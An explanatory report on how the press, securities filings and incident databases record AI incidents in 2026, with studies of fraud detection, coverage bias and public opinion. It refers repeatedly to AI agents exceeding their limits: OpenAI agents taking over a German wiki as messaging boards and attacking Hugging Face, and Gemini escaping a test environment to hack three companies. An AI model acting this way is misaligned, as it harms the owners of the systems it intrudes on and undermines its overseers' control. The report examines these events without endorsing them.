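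In the German wiki case, the press's lead time varies by fact. The researchers released their own report the day Reuters published its story, so without Reuters the public would have learned just as early that agents had taken over the site, though fewer people might have noticed. *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) covered the findings the same day. The claim that OpenAI officials had known for weeks came from Reuters' own sources, and nobody else seems to have been about to publish it.

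It is unclear whether Reuters reported the episode before regulators knew of it, because the European Commission would not say when it had received OpenAI's incident report. If the report arrived before 4 September, officials knew about the episode before the public did. If it arrived later, the Reuters story may have prompted OpenAI to send it. OpenAI said on 5 September that it was working with dozens of regulators worldwide on such issues (The Straits Times, *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour*, 2026), but that does not establish when the report arrived.

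The short delay in the Hugging Face case applies only to OpenAI's acknowledgement of its part. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the day after the attack was announced, as an ordinary customer worried about its own data. Four days later, OpenAI told the public that its agents were responsible. But its monitoring had raised an alert on 27 June, and the company apparently did not disclose the alert until its technical report of 26 August, 60 days later.

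#### What these cases cannot show

Four cases cannot show how often the press is first, especially since three were included because it was. They also cannot show how long a typical delay lasts, because the table cannot include facts that companies are still withholding, and those delays are still growing. Three of the four cases concern OpenAI, but that may only reflect how much attention reporters pay it.

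### What studies of corporate fraud have measured

#### How often reporters come first

For *The Press as a Watchdog for Accounting Fraud* (2006), the accounting researcher Gregory Miller studied 263 companies against which the SEC had brought accounting enforcement cases between 1987 and 2002. For 75 of them, or 29%, he found articles that had raised the problem before the company or the SEC announced it. Nobody studying AI has yet had a list of cases like this one, which was not compiled by journalists.

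Some of those articles rested on the reporters' own investigation and analysis, while others repeated allegations that analysts, auditors or plaintiffs had already made. The stock market reacted only to the original work, which suggests that the other articles gave investors no new information. The 29% figure is therefore too high by the definition of press disclosure used here. Miller also found that reporters favoured companies and frauds that would interest many readers and were easy to investigate.

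*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, traced who first revealed each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. The cases came mainly from shareholder lawsuits. Employees accounted for 17% of the detections, the media and industry regulators for 13% each, auditors for 10% and the SEC for 7%.

The two estimates of the press's share, 29% and 13%, differ partly because the studies count different things. Miller counted any article that came before the official announcement. Dyck and his co-authors credited whoever exposed the fraud, so if an analyst raised doubts and a newspaper repeated them, the credit went to the analyst.

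Dyck and his co-authors also studied what motivates people to expose fraud. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Journalists seemed to be motivated more by reputation, and mainly in large cases, where a scoop can greatly advance a career.

#### How much nobody finds

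Neither study could count frauds that stayed hidden. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) later estimated how common these are, using the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002. Andersen's former clients had to hire new auditors and came under unusually close scrutiny. If that scrutiny exposed almost all the fraud at those companies, the lower detection rate at other companies implies that only about a third of corporate fraud comes to light in normal times.

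The Hugging Face intrusion had a slightly similar effect on the AI industry. It prompted Irregular's review of its old tests and the search that led to the German wiki. Both turned up events from May that nobody had disclosed, which suggests that outsiders had been missing a good deal before July. But the whole industry came under scrutiny at once, so there is no comparison group for calculating how much they had missed.

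#### What happens when a newspaper closes

Reporters may also prevent misconduct, because managers who expect exposure have a reason to behave better. Jonas Heese, Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos and Caspar David Peter tested this in *When the Local Newspaper Leaves Town* (2022). They compared changes in recorded violations at listed companies' local facilities after a local newspaper closed with changes at facilities elsewhere over the same period, which removes nationwide trends. After a closure, violations rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%.

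The researchers also checked whether local economic conditions could explain the result and concluded that they did not. The much larger rise in penalties may mean that the extra violations were more serious. The data include only violations that regulators caught, so if regulators get tips from newspapers, misconduct probably rose more than the measured amount.

#### What carries over to AI companies

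The ranking of who detected the most fraud is probably a better guide to AI than the percentages. Employees exposed more fraud than reporters did, and much of the best reporting on AI safety has also depended on employees. But people who report AI safety problems have little chance of earning the kind of reward available to health-care whistleblowers. If money matters as much as Dyck and his co-authors found, AI employees will come forward less often than they could. Miller's finding about newsworthy companies should also hold for AI, so a failure at OpenAI is much more likely to reach a newspaper than the same failure at a little-known developer.

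The press's share of detections does not apply to private companies, because several of the other detectors hardly exist for them. Short sellers cannot bet against shares that are not publicly traded, and few analysts study a company that publishes no accounts. With fewer rivals, reporters could find a larger share of whatever comes to light. Less could still come to light overall, because reporters would also lack the public accounts they analyse and the experts whose doubts they report. Google and Meta are publicly traded, but a failed safety test would not appear in their financial accounts.

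The newspaper study is harder to apply to AI companies because it concerns local papers and breaches of existing rules. National newspapers cover the leading AI developers, which have no legal duty to disclose much of what they keep quiet. The threat of exposure may well make a developer more careful, but the 1.1% figure doesn't show how much more.

### What companies tell investors about AI incidents

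Listed companies in the United States must publish regular reports for investors, so researchers can systematically check whether a company mentioned an AI incident. Two teams did so in 2026, with seemingly very different results. One found that companies had specifically described about 1% of incidents, while the other found that they had disclosed about half.

#### Looking for the event

Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, started with 1,389 incidents dated from 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection compiled largely from news reports. They kept the incidents that they could confidently connect to an American listed company, which left 307 at 21 companies. Alphabet, Google's parent, accounted for 86 and Meta for 81. For each incident they searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports over the next 12 months. (A current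 report announces a particular event between the regular reports.)

The companies specifically described four of the 307 incidents. For another three, they reported a lawsuit or investigation that followed, without clearly identifying the incident. A second coder disagreed with the classification of all three, so seven is an upper limit. In 278 cases the company used only general language about the technology or the type of harm, and in 22 it said nothing relevant.

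Chincholikar and Chawla checked for missed disclosures by reading the full filings for 40 of the apparently undisclosed incidents, without using search terms, and found none. When they extended the search to 24 months, the result did not change.

#### Looking for the type of risk

In a broader study, the preprint *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined three public databases into a set of 9,001 incidents and collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies. For 1,901 of the incidents, a company involved had made suitable filings both before and after the incident. AI models sorted the incidents and the passages in the filings into 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or security vulnerabilities. On samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages, the main model agreed closely with a human coder.

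An incident counted as disclosed if the company's next regular filing mentioned the same type of risk, or if the company reported the specific incident. By this test, companies disclosed 944 of the 1,901 incidents, or 49.7%. In 845 of these cases, the company had already named that type of risk before the incident. Of the remaining incidents, 950 involved a type of risk that the company named neither before nor after, and seven involved one that it had named before but not after.

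A hack at Meta shows how lenient this test is. In April 2026, hackers got the company's AI support assistant to give them control of other people's Instagram accounts. Meta had warned in general terms about security weaknesses in its AI in its January annual report, so the incident counts as disclosed. Meta later revised the passage but did not acknowledge that the risk had become real. Under Chincholikar and Chawla's scheme, such a warning would count only as general language.

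Most of the disagreement disappears when both studies look for the event itself.

| What the filing had to contain | Study | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| The event itself | Chincholikar and Chawla | 4 of 307 (1.3%) |
| The event itself | Allmendinger and colleagues | 33 of 1,901 (1.7%) |
| The event or a legal consequence | Chincholikar and Chawla | 7 of 307 (2.3%) |
| General language matching both the technology and the harm | Chincholikar and Chawla | 84 of 307 (27.4%) |
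| The same type of risk, or the event itself | Allmendinger and colleagues | 944 of 1,901 (49.7%) |
| General language matching the technology, the harm or both | Chincholikar and Chawla | 278 of 307 (90.6%) |

The samples overlap but are not identical, so small differences between the rows mean little. The more specifically a filing had to describe the event, the fewer incidents met the test. The broader measures show whether investors had a warning about a type of danger. Only the top rows matter to a reader who wants to know what actually happened, and on those both studies found filings almost useless.

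Allmendinger and colleagues found that, by the broader measure, filings covered 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Companies have warned about far more risks since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. The share of incidents whose type never appeared in the company's filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But companies do not seem to have been responding to their own failures. When a company had not named a risk before an incident, it later named the risk or reported the incident only 9% of the time.

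#### Why leaving out an incident is usually legal

A company must tell investors about material facts, which are those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. An AI-generated image in Google Search could badly mislead the people who see it and still have a trivial financial effect on Alphabet. The few incidents that companies described fit this rule. Zillow, a property company, reported a loss of about $304 million on its program for buying and selling homes by algorithm. General Motors reported $478 million in restructuring costs at Cruise, its self-driving car business. Most of the other incidents had led to lawsuits or official investigations.

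Chincholikar and Chawla found no sign that companies were more likely to disclose the more harmful incidents. But with only seven disclosures, their test would have detected only a very large difference, so the result is weak evidence that severity makes no difference.

American law is also harder on misleading statements than on silence. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that investors cannot sue over a pure omission under the main rule against securities fraud, although the SEC can still act. A company runs a greater risk if it describes a danger as hypothetical after the danger has occurred. The SEC has settled such charges with Facebook, the publisher Pearson, and Altaba (formerly Yahoo). The general warnings that both studies found could therefore cause more legal trouble than leaving the subject out, but neither study claims any particular company broke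 the law.

The low figures also do not mean that the press was first with the other 98% of incidents. Chincholikar and Chawla looked only at three types of filing, so they would have counted an incident as missing even if the company had announced it on its website, in a product recall or on a call with investors. Victims, police forces and researchers also publish incidents before newspapers report them.

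#### How long incidents take to enter the record

Allmendinger and colleagues also come closest to a large-scale measure of delay. In cases where they knew both dates, the date a database gave for an incident was a median of 117 days after the harm began. The middle half of these cases ranged from 5 to 485 days.

This counts from the start of the harm, which the company may have learned of much later, so it does not measure disclosure delay. The database date can also be well after the first article. Still, the range shows that the months-long gaps in the Gemini and wiki cases were not unusual.

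#### What a sample drawn from news cannot measure

Both studies depend on databases that draw largely on news coverage, so neither can show how much the press missed. Suppose 100 incidents occur at listed companies, newspapers report 20 of them, and the companies disclose two of those 20 in their filings. A researcher using a news-based database would find that companies had disclosed 10%. If 1,000 incidents had occurred and newspapers had still reported only 20, the researcher would get the same result, because the 980 unreported incidents would not be in the database.

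Private companies are mostly missing as well. Allmendinger and colleagues found that 6,771 of their 9,001 incidents involved no company registered with the SEC. They linked OpenAI to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet, but had to exclude it because it did not file with the SEC.

To estimate what reporters miss, researchers would need a list of incidents that did not come from the news, as Miller had for accounting fraud. The 80-plus incidents that California says OpenAI acknowledged to investigators could become such a list for one company, if the details ever come out in court. California's yearly summaries will be less useful because they will omit company names, making it hard to tell which events newspapers had already reported.

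## What news coverage misses or gets wrong

Most research on AI incidents, including the studies of securities filings, starts from databases that people or software compile from the news. Events that no newsroom covers rarely reach these databases, and mistakes in articles can be copied into them.

### How a news report becomes a database entry

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database through a form on its website. Most submissions are news articles, though some are court filings, academic papers or social media posts. An editor checks that each submission describes an alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system, and groups reports of the same event into one entry. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) studied 962 entries, which contained between one and 58 reports each.

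AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also reviews public submissions. It covers both harms and disputes, such as a complaint that a company trained a model on competitors' images. It counts an event as an incident only if it becomes public.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the more automated AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. A news service supplies clusters of articles, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and unrelated news. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards there, compared with 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database.

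The monitor's total is higher partly because of its method. The software processes news in four-day windows, so it may record a later article about the same event as a new event. Reuters published its first story on the German wiki on 4 September and a follow-up about other sites on 9 September, far enough apart for this to happen. The monitor also picks up articles about general trends that describe no particular event.

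The AI Incident Database has fewer duplicates but depends on a small group of people. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) found that four named people had submitted about half of the database's 657 incidents as of May 2024. The Guardian, The Verge and The New York Times supplied the most articles. According to Mengesha and colleagues, most contributors submit articles they come across while reading, although some set up alerts or use translation software to search the foreign press. They could easily miss an event that only a regional newspaper covered.

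News articles also rarely explain why a system failed. The founders of the AI Incident Database modelled it on aviation safety databases, which draw on investigations by specialists who can examine the wreckage. In 2023 the editors began recording official responses from the companies involved, partly hoping to get similar detail. Richards and colleagues found that only 5.8% of the incidents added after that had a response.

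### The six filters

Mengesha and colleagues describe the path from an event to a database entry as a funnel with six stages:

1. **Detection:** the harm happens, and someone is able to notice it.
2. **Attribution:** someone recognises it as an AI failure.
3. **Recording:** someone makes a record, and the record survives.
4. **Disclosure and reporting:** the record reaches a person who reports it.
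5. **Capture:** the database picks up the report.
6. **Scope:** the event fits the database's definition.

The German wiki activity stalled at the second stage because the moderator thought the agents' edits were spam. The Gemini intrusions had passed the first three stages by late July but went no further until the Wall Street Journal asked about them.

Reporters matter most at the fourth stage, but they also matter at the fifth because the databases draw mainly on news coverage. The effects of the stages multiply, so a type of harm at a moderate disadvantage in several stages can almost disappear from the record.

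The table shows this with invented pass rates. Suppose two harms each happen 10,000 times a year. In the first, a delivery robot injures a pedestrian in an American city. In the second, a credit-scoring system wrongly refuses somebody a loan in a country where few people speak English. Each percentage is the share of cases reaching a stage that pass it.

| Stage | Robot injuries: pass rate | Cases left | Wrong loan refusals: pass rate | Cases left |
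|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 10,000 | | 10,000 |
| Detection | 90% | 9,000 | 50% | 5,000 |
| Attribution | 90% | 8,100 | 20% | 1,000 |
| Recording | 80% | 6,480 | 50% | 500 |
| Disclosure and reporting | 50% | 3,240 | 10% | 50 |
| Capture | 50% | 1,620 | 20% | 10 |
| Scope | 90% | 1,458 | 90% | 9 |

The database would contain 162 times as many robot injuries as loan refusals, even though the two were equally common. The pass rates differ by no more than a factor of five at any single stage.

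The model also shows how a count can rise when the harm does not. If a newspaper began covering credit scoring and the share of cases that someone reported rose from 10% to 50%, the database would contain 45 refusals the next year instead of nine. Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are safer to use than totals because a stable bias cancels out in year-to-year comparisons. This is right in principle, but press interest in AI has been far from stable.

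### What the databases over-represent and under-represent

#### Countries and companies

In May 2024 the United States accounted for 424 of AIAAIC's 905 incidents, or 47%, according to Agarwal and Nene. Britain accounted for 6.5%, China for 5.9% and India for 2.3%. American companies and users adopted many AI products early, so some of the gap is probably real. But India has more than four times as many people as the United States and about a twentieth as many recorded incidents, which is hard to explain without a difference in coverage.

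Tesla, Facebook and Google appeared most often in the AI Incident Database as deployers, the companies that had put the system involved into use. They have enormous numbers of customers, so more can go wrong, and they are famous, so reporters are more likely to cover what does. It's impossible to tell from the counts how much each factor contributed.

#### Slow and private harms

According to Mengesha and colleagues, the incidents most likely to reach a database are sudden, dramatic and clearly caused by AI, with an English-speaking victim who is willing and able to complain. Gradual incidents spread across many people, none of whom has lost enough to sue, are the least likely to be recorded.

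Research on children shows how this affects the apparent pattern of harm. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 incidents in which AI harmed, or plausibly could have harmed, someone under 18. In 447 of them, about a third, the main harm was sexualisation or sexual exploitation, often through fake nude images. In 79, it was addiction or compulsive use.

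The figures from Jiao and colleagues do not show that sexualised images harm more children than compulsive use does. When a fake nude circulates in a school, parents can report it, police can investigate and newspapers can cover the case. A child may gradually come to depend on a chatbot without any single event that anyone could report. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge this and treat their figures as a description of public reporting, not of how common each harm is.

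The study's sources were mostly in English, and the researchers did not record where incidents took place, so the study cannot show how the pattern differs between countries. It contains no accounts directly from children, because every incident came through a journalist, litigant, regulator or company. The OECD monitor supplied 1,143 of the 1,331 incidents. The researchers removed duplicates but warn that the databases may still have recorded related events separately.

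#### A harm measured in two ways

Mengesha and colleagues compared a database count with an independent estimate of how many conversations with American users who sought support over suicide or self-harm ended with the chatbot encouraging it or failing to discourage it. After removing duplicates and general articles, they found one relevant incident in the OECD monitor in 2024 and three in 2025.

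The estimate is based on figures that OpenAI published about how often users show signs of suicidal intent and how often its models respond badly. Assuming that other companies' chatbots had similar rates gives about 2.4 million bad conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

These numbers are rough, and they do not mean that the press missed millions of stories. The incidents in the database involved people who had died or been hurt, and most bad replies presumably did not end that way. But anyone who used the database alone to judge whether chatbots were becoming safer would have wrongly concluded that they were getting worse. The estimated number of conversations in which users sought this kind of support tripled, from 4 million to 12 million, while the share that went badly fell from 60% to about a third.

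News coverage can also make AI look more reliable than it is. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insurance for AI, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) noted that incidents in the AI Incident Database roughly doubled between 2023 and 2025, while businesses' spending on access to leading models grew 25-fold. From these and other measures, they cautiously concluded that AI was becoming more reliable per unit of use. The trend remained when they left the database out, so their conclusion does not depend only on news reports. But they suspect that under-reporting has grown as AI has become routine. If so, part of the apparent improvement may only reflect reporters losing interest in familiar failures.

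### Errors that appear as a story is repeated

Most people read another outlet's summary of a story, or a summary of that summary, rather than the original report. Each writer may accidentally change a detail.

#### Who owns Irregular

The culture site Complex reported that Alphabet, Google's parent company, owns Irregular, the firm that ran the Gemini tests. Other accounts based on the Journal's report describe Irregular as an outside contractor. Kerns called it a third-party firm, and Hindustan Times called it a Tel Aviv-based cybersecurity firm. The writer at Complex probably confused Irregular with Google, which Alphabet does own.

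Complex also said Irregular had argued that the intrusions did not warrant public disclosure because they had done no harm. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) attributed that argument to Google. So did The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms*, which carried the Indian news agency ANI's summary of the Journal's report.

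These two mistakes misrepresent who was responsible for what. Irregular left the test environment connected to the internet, and Google decided to say nothing in public. A reader of Complex would blame Irregular for the silence and might blame a part of Google's corporate group for the faulty test.

A careful reader could have spotted the ownership error without finding the original article. Irregular had also run tests for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and it would be odd for three of Google's competitors to let an Alphabet subsidiary test their models.

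#### When OpenAI learned of the wiki activity

When OpenAI learned that its agents had taken over the German wiki is disputed, and summaries of the Reuters story added to the confusion. NDTV's *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected* reprinted the Reuters text. Engadget, the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, Nolan in Fortune, and the British radio station LBC (*Swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked wiki sites to use as messaging boards*) each gave their own version.

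| Account | Who knew | Since when | Source given for the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters text in NDTV | OpenAI officials | "Weeks ago" | Two people familiar with the matter |
| Engadget | OpenAI | "Only" weeks ago | Described as "reportedly" |
| Antena 3 | The company's leadership | The previous week | None in that sentence |
| LBC | OpenAI officials | "Weeks ago" | None in that sentence |
| Nolan | OpenAI employees | For weeks | Unnamed employees, through Reuters |

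Antena 3's version changes the timeline the most. Reuters published on Friday 4 September, so "last week" would mean between 24 and 30 August, about when the outside researchers made their discovery. By that account, OpenAI had kept quiet for at most 11 days, but the first visits to the wiki from OpenAI's network came nearly 11 weeks before the Reuters story.

Engadget's "only" is a smaller change, but it suggests that OpenAI had not known any earlier, which Reuters did not claim. LBC's version looks more certain than the original because its sentence omits the two anonymous sources. Nolan called those sources employees, though "familiar with the matter" could also describe a contractor, a lawyer or a former employee. She did make clear that OpenAI had not said when it learned of the activity.

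Headlines and summaries added errors. The summary of Stanciuc's article described the activity as undetected until late August. Outsiders may not have detected it before then, but OpenAI probably had. NDTV's headline combined two incidents. In the Reuters text, the undetected "heist" was the attack on Hugging Face, not the takeover of the wiki.

#### How to check a repeated claim

The most reliable check is to read the exact wording of the original article. If it is behind a paywall, comparing two or three independent summaries will usually show which details it contained. A detail that appears in only one summary is suspect unless its writer names a new source for it.

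Ten outlets that repeat a Reuters report are all relaying one newsroom's findings. The Tribune says it published ANI's text as received and takes no responsibility for its accuracy.

Readers should also check who is said to know the fact, and whether the summary still mentions them. They should convert phrases such as "weeks ago" into dates, counting from the day the original appeared. If a claim assigns blame, it helps to ask who controlled the system, who knew about the event and who decided whether to publish, since a hurried summary can easily mix up those roles.

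### Whether money and access compromise newsrooms

Some critics make a more serious charge, that newsrooms get AI stories wrong out of self-interest. Some suspect them of protecting companies that pay them, and others suspect them of attacking companies that the newsrooms are suing or that their donors distrust.

#### Licensing deals

Many publishers have sold AI companies the right to use their articles. News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal, signed a deal with OpenAI in May 2024. The Journal reported that the deal could be worth more than $250 million over five years. Vox Media and The Atlantic made deals with OpenAI the same month, and Reuters agreed in October 2024 to supply news to Meta's chatbot. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to fund Axios' expansion into four more American cities.

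There is good evidence from other industries that this kind of money can affect coverage. *Advertising Spending and Media Bias* (2021), by Graham Beattie, Ruben Durante, Brian Knight and Ananya Sen, found that American newspapers gave less coverage to car safety recalls by manufacturers that had advertised with them more regularly over the previous two years. Competition from other newspapers reduced the effect.

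An earlier study suggests that the effect varies by type of publication. *Do Ads Influence Editors?* (Jonathan Reuter and Eric Zitzewitz, 2006) found that three personal-finance magazines were more likely to recommend mutual funds from companies that had advertised with them, but found no such pattern at the New York Times or the Wall Street Journal.

Licensing probably creates less pressure than advertising. An advertiser can withdraw next month's advertisements after a hostile story, while a company that has signed a five-year licence generally has to keep paying. The News Corp deal also averages about $50 million a year, less than 1% of the group's revenue. But the contract will eventually come up for renewal, and a small publisher could find it much harder to lose such a deal.

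Several newsrooms with such ties have published stories that embarrassed the company concerned.

| Newsroom | Tie | Story about the same company |
|---|---|---|
| The Wall Street Journal | Owner's licence with OpenAI, May 2024 | The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra after poor test results, September 2026 |
| Reuters | Licence with Meta, October 2024 | Meta's internal guidelines for its chatbots, August 2025 |
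| Axios | Funding from OpenAI, January 2025 | The warning signs OpenAI missed before the attack on Hugging Face, 2026 |
| Vox | Owner's licence with OpenAI, 29 May 2024 | OpenAI's exit agreements, 17 May 2024 |

The Reuters story is probably the best counterexample. It revealed that Meta's guidelines had allowed chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children, less than a year after Reuters had agreed to supply Meta with news. Vox's article, by contrast, came before its deal. The two companies may well have been negotiating when it appeared, and neither the article nor the follow-up prevented the deal. The union representing Vox Media's journalists complained that management had told them about the deal without warning, and reporters can hardly have been protecting a deal they did not know about. Kelsey Piper, who wrote the articles, said her editor had assured her in writing that nobody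 would interfere with such coverage.

These examples rule out the strongest version of the charge, that paying a publisher guarantees its silence. Payment could still have a weaker effect that these examples would not show, because readers cannot see which stories editors dropped, delayed or toned down.

A better test, suggested by the car-recall study, would compare how much space newsrooms with and without deals gave to each of several events they all knew about, such as the intrusions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had all acknowledged by September 2026. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

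#### Lawsuits

The New York Times has been suing OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright since December 2023, so readers may suspect it of covering them too harshly. In May 2025 it also agreed to license its articles to Amazon, which has invested billions in OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. The lawsuit and the Amazon deal could both make unflattering stories about OpenAI more welcome at the newspaper's parent company.

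How well OpenAI monitors its tests is irrelevant to whether it infringed copyright, so the article about the two employees' warnings would do little to help the lawsuit. Newsrooms with the opposite incentive have also published equally damaging facts about OpenAI. If the lawsuit affects coverage, it is more likely to influence which subjects reporters choose and how they word their articles than to lead them to invent facts.

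#### Access

Reporters who cover AI companies want interviews, advance briefings and early access to new models, and companies can stop providing them. Guy Shani and James Westphal found in *Persona Non Grata?* (2016) that chief executives distanced themselves from journalists who had criticised the leadership of other companies. Journalists who received this treatment wrote less negatively afterwards.

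That finding makes access a more plausible source of bias than licensing, because the pressure falls on the reporter who writes the story rather than on the owner. Access should matter most for routine coverage of product launches. The wiki story didn't depend on access granted by OpenAI, since its evidence came from a public website and from insiders who spoke without permission.

Critics of AI companies also control reporters' access to information. The researchers who found the wiki activity gave their report exclusively to Reuters, and a reporter who wants another exclusive from the same source has some reason not to question the report too closely.

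#### Philanthropic funding

Some foundations pay for reporting on AI. The Omidyar Network has supported the Associated Press's coverage. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism places fellows in newsrooms, and its funders have included Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving also gives heavily to organisations working on AI risk, and its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. Vox discloses that Future Perfect, the section where Piper worked, has received money from a foundation whose main funder was another early investor in Anthropic.

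A sceptic can fairly say that people who already believe AI is dangerous, some of whom have held a stake in a competitor of OpenAI, are paying for stories about those dangers. The funding is most likely to affect which subjects get attention. A grant for reporting on AI safety will produce more of it, and perhaps less reporting on subjects such as wrongful loan refusals, which are already hard to get on the public record.

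A story's accuracy is a separate question from who funded it. Piper's second article relied on OpenAI's own incorporation papers, whose contents would have been the same whoever paid her salary. Funding matters more when a story depends on an anonymous source or on the writer's judgement of how worrying a test result is, because readers then have to trust the newsroom's choices.

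## What coverage changes in public understanding

An accurate story that reaches millions of people can affect how much they think about AI, what they know about it, and what they want governments or companies to do. Evidence for one of these effects is not evidence for the others. A person may see headlines about rogue agents every day without learning whether the agents hurt anybody, or may know the Gemini case in detail and still oppose new regulation.

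Experiments on other subjects show that news can strongly affect attention and knowledge, at least briefly, but the best recent experiment found almost no immediate effect on policy preferences. Pollsters have repeatedly measured opinions about AI, but nobody seems to have tested what the public knows about the incidents of 2026.

### Agenda-setting and framing

Agenda-setting is the influence of news on which subjects people consider important. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw introduced the term in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972). They asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most in the 1968 presidential election, and compared the answers with how much news outlets had covered each issue. The two matched almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.97.

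In a 1982 study, Shanto Iyengar, Mark Peters and Donald Kinder tested whether news coverage changes which problems people consider important. They edited extra stories into television newscasts. After several days, viewers who had seen added stories about weaknesses in American defence considered defence a more important problem than they had before. Because the researchers chose the added stories, this change could not be explained by editors following their audience's interests.

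Framing is the choice of which aspects of an event to emphasise. Robert Entman wrote in 1993 that people can use a frame to define a problem, identify its cause, judge who is at fault and suggest a remedy. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a disease expected to kill 600 people. When they described one programme as certain to save 200 of them, 72% of participants preferred it to a gamble. When they told another group that 400 people would die under the same programme, only 22% chose it.

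News frames usually differ in content as well as wording. In *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991), Iyengar found that people were more likely to blame the poor for poverty after watching a report about one poor person than after watching a report about poverty as a national problem. Most stories about AI incidents also describe one event at one company, which may lead readers to blame that company and overlook testing practices across the industry.

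### Experiments with working newsrooms

*How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (King, Schneer and White, 2017) provides the strongest causal evidence on how news coverage affects public attention. The researchers spent nearly five years persuading 48 mostly small American news outlets to take part, 33 of them in the main experiment. For each trial, two to five outlets agreed to write about one subject within a broad policy area, such as jobs, immigration or climate. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks that they expected to be similar and randomly chose one for publication. They compared the number of Twitter posts about the policy area in the two weeks.

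Over 35 trials, posts rose by 19.4% on the first day, and the effect faded to about zero by the sixth. The extra posts over the week, about 13,000 on average, equalled 62.7% of a normal day's volume, or 10.4% of a normal week's. The Harvard Gazette reported only that discussion rose by more than 62%, which readers could easily take to mean that it stayed that high all week.

A press disclosure about an AI company may have a larger effect than the experiment measured, because the experiment excluded breaking news. It used only stories that could wait for a random date, mostly in quiet weeks. King and his co-authors also looked informally at New York Times scoops. Discussion of water policy rose by more than 300% for a day after a scoop about fracking and drinking water, but a single example chosen after the fact cannot establish a typical effect.

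The researchers did not measure what anyone learned, and a person can post about an article after reading only the headline. The balance of opinion in the posts moved 2.3 percentage points towards the articles' position, but this could be because people who already agreed posted more.

The best evidence on how coverage changes knowledge is from Germany. In *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*, Anand, King and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with more than 15,000 visitors to Focus Online, a large news site. Volunteers browsed what looked like the normal homepage, where some saw a true story and others saw a false version of it. The researchers then asked them about the facts, a related attitude and a policy, and told those who had seen a false story what was true.

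In the experiment on crime, 68.5% of people who read the true story knew that crime had fallen, compared with 35.2% of those who read that it had risen. The two groups did not differ noticeably in how safe they felt or in their support for facial recognition in public places. Experiments on unemployment, renewable energy and the gender pay gap had similar results.

The 33-point gap measures the effect of reading an accurate story rather than a false one. It is probably larger than the effect of reading an accurate story rather than none, because the false version misled its readers. The researchers also asked their questions immediately after one short visit, so opinions might change after months of coverage.

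When Anand and colleagues presented the same stories as advertising from an invented outlet, the gap in the crime experiment was still 23.7 points. Readers believed much of what they read even when no newsroom had checked it. An AI company's own account of an incident could therefore shape what people believe nearly as much as a newspaper's, whether or not it is accurate.

### Opinion before and after the summer of 2026

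The Hugging Face intrusion, the German wiki story and the Gemini disclosure all became public between July and September 2026. If they changed public opinion about AI, the change should appear in the answers to questions that pollsters asked before and after.

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) includes one such question, which the pollster had also asked in March and in April 2025 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reported results from a Reuters/Ipsos series that began in March. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, provides a third comparison in *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

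| View of AI | Earlier readings | Latest reading | Pollster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will do more harm than good in daily life | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Has a negative impact on society | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) | Reuters/Ipsos |
| Needs more regulation | 60% (December 2025) | 66% (October 2026) | Navigator Research |

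The Quinnipiac series is the most useful because it includes a poll from March, well before the incidents. Pessimism rose by 11 points in the year before that poll and had not risen further by September. Much of the earlier increase probably came from people who previously had no opinion, whose share fell from 18% to 11%.

Reuters/Ipsos recorded a small rise from August to September, but the Hugging Face intrusion was already public in August. Sampling error alone could easily produce a three-point difference between polls of this size (1,277 respondents in September and a similar number in August). Navigator recorded a larger rise of six points, but this was over ten months, and its two readings do not show how much of the rise came after July.

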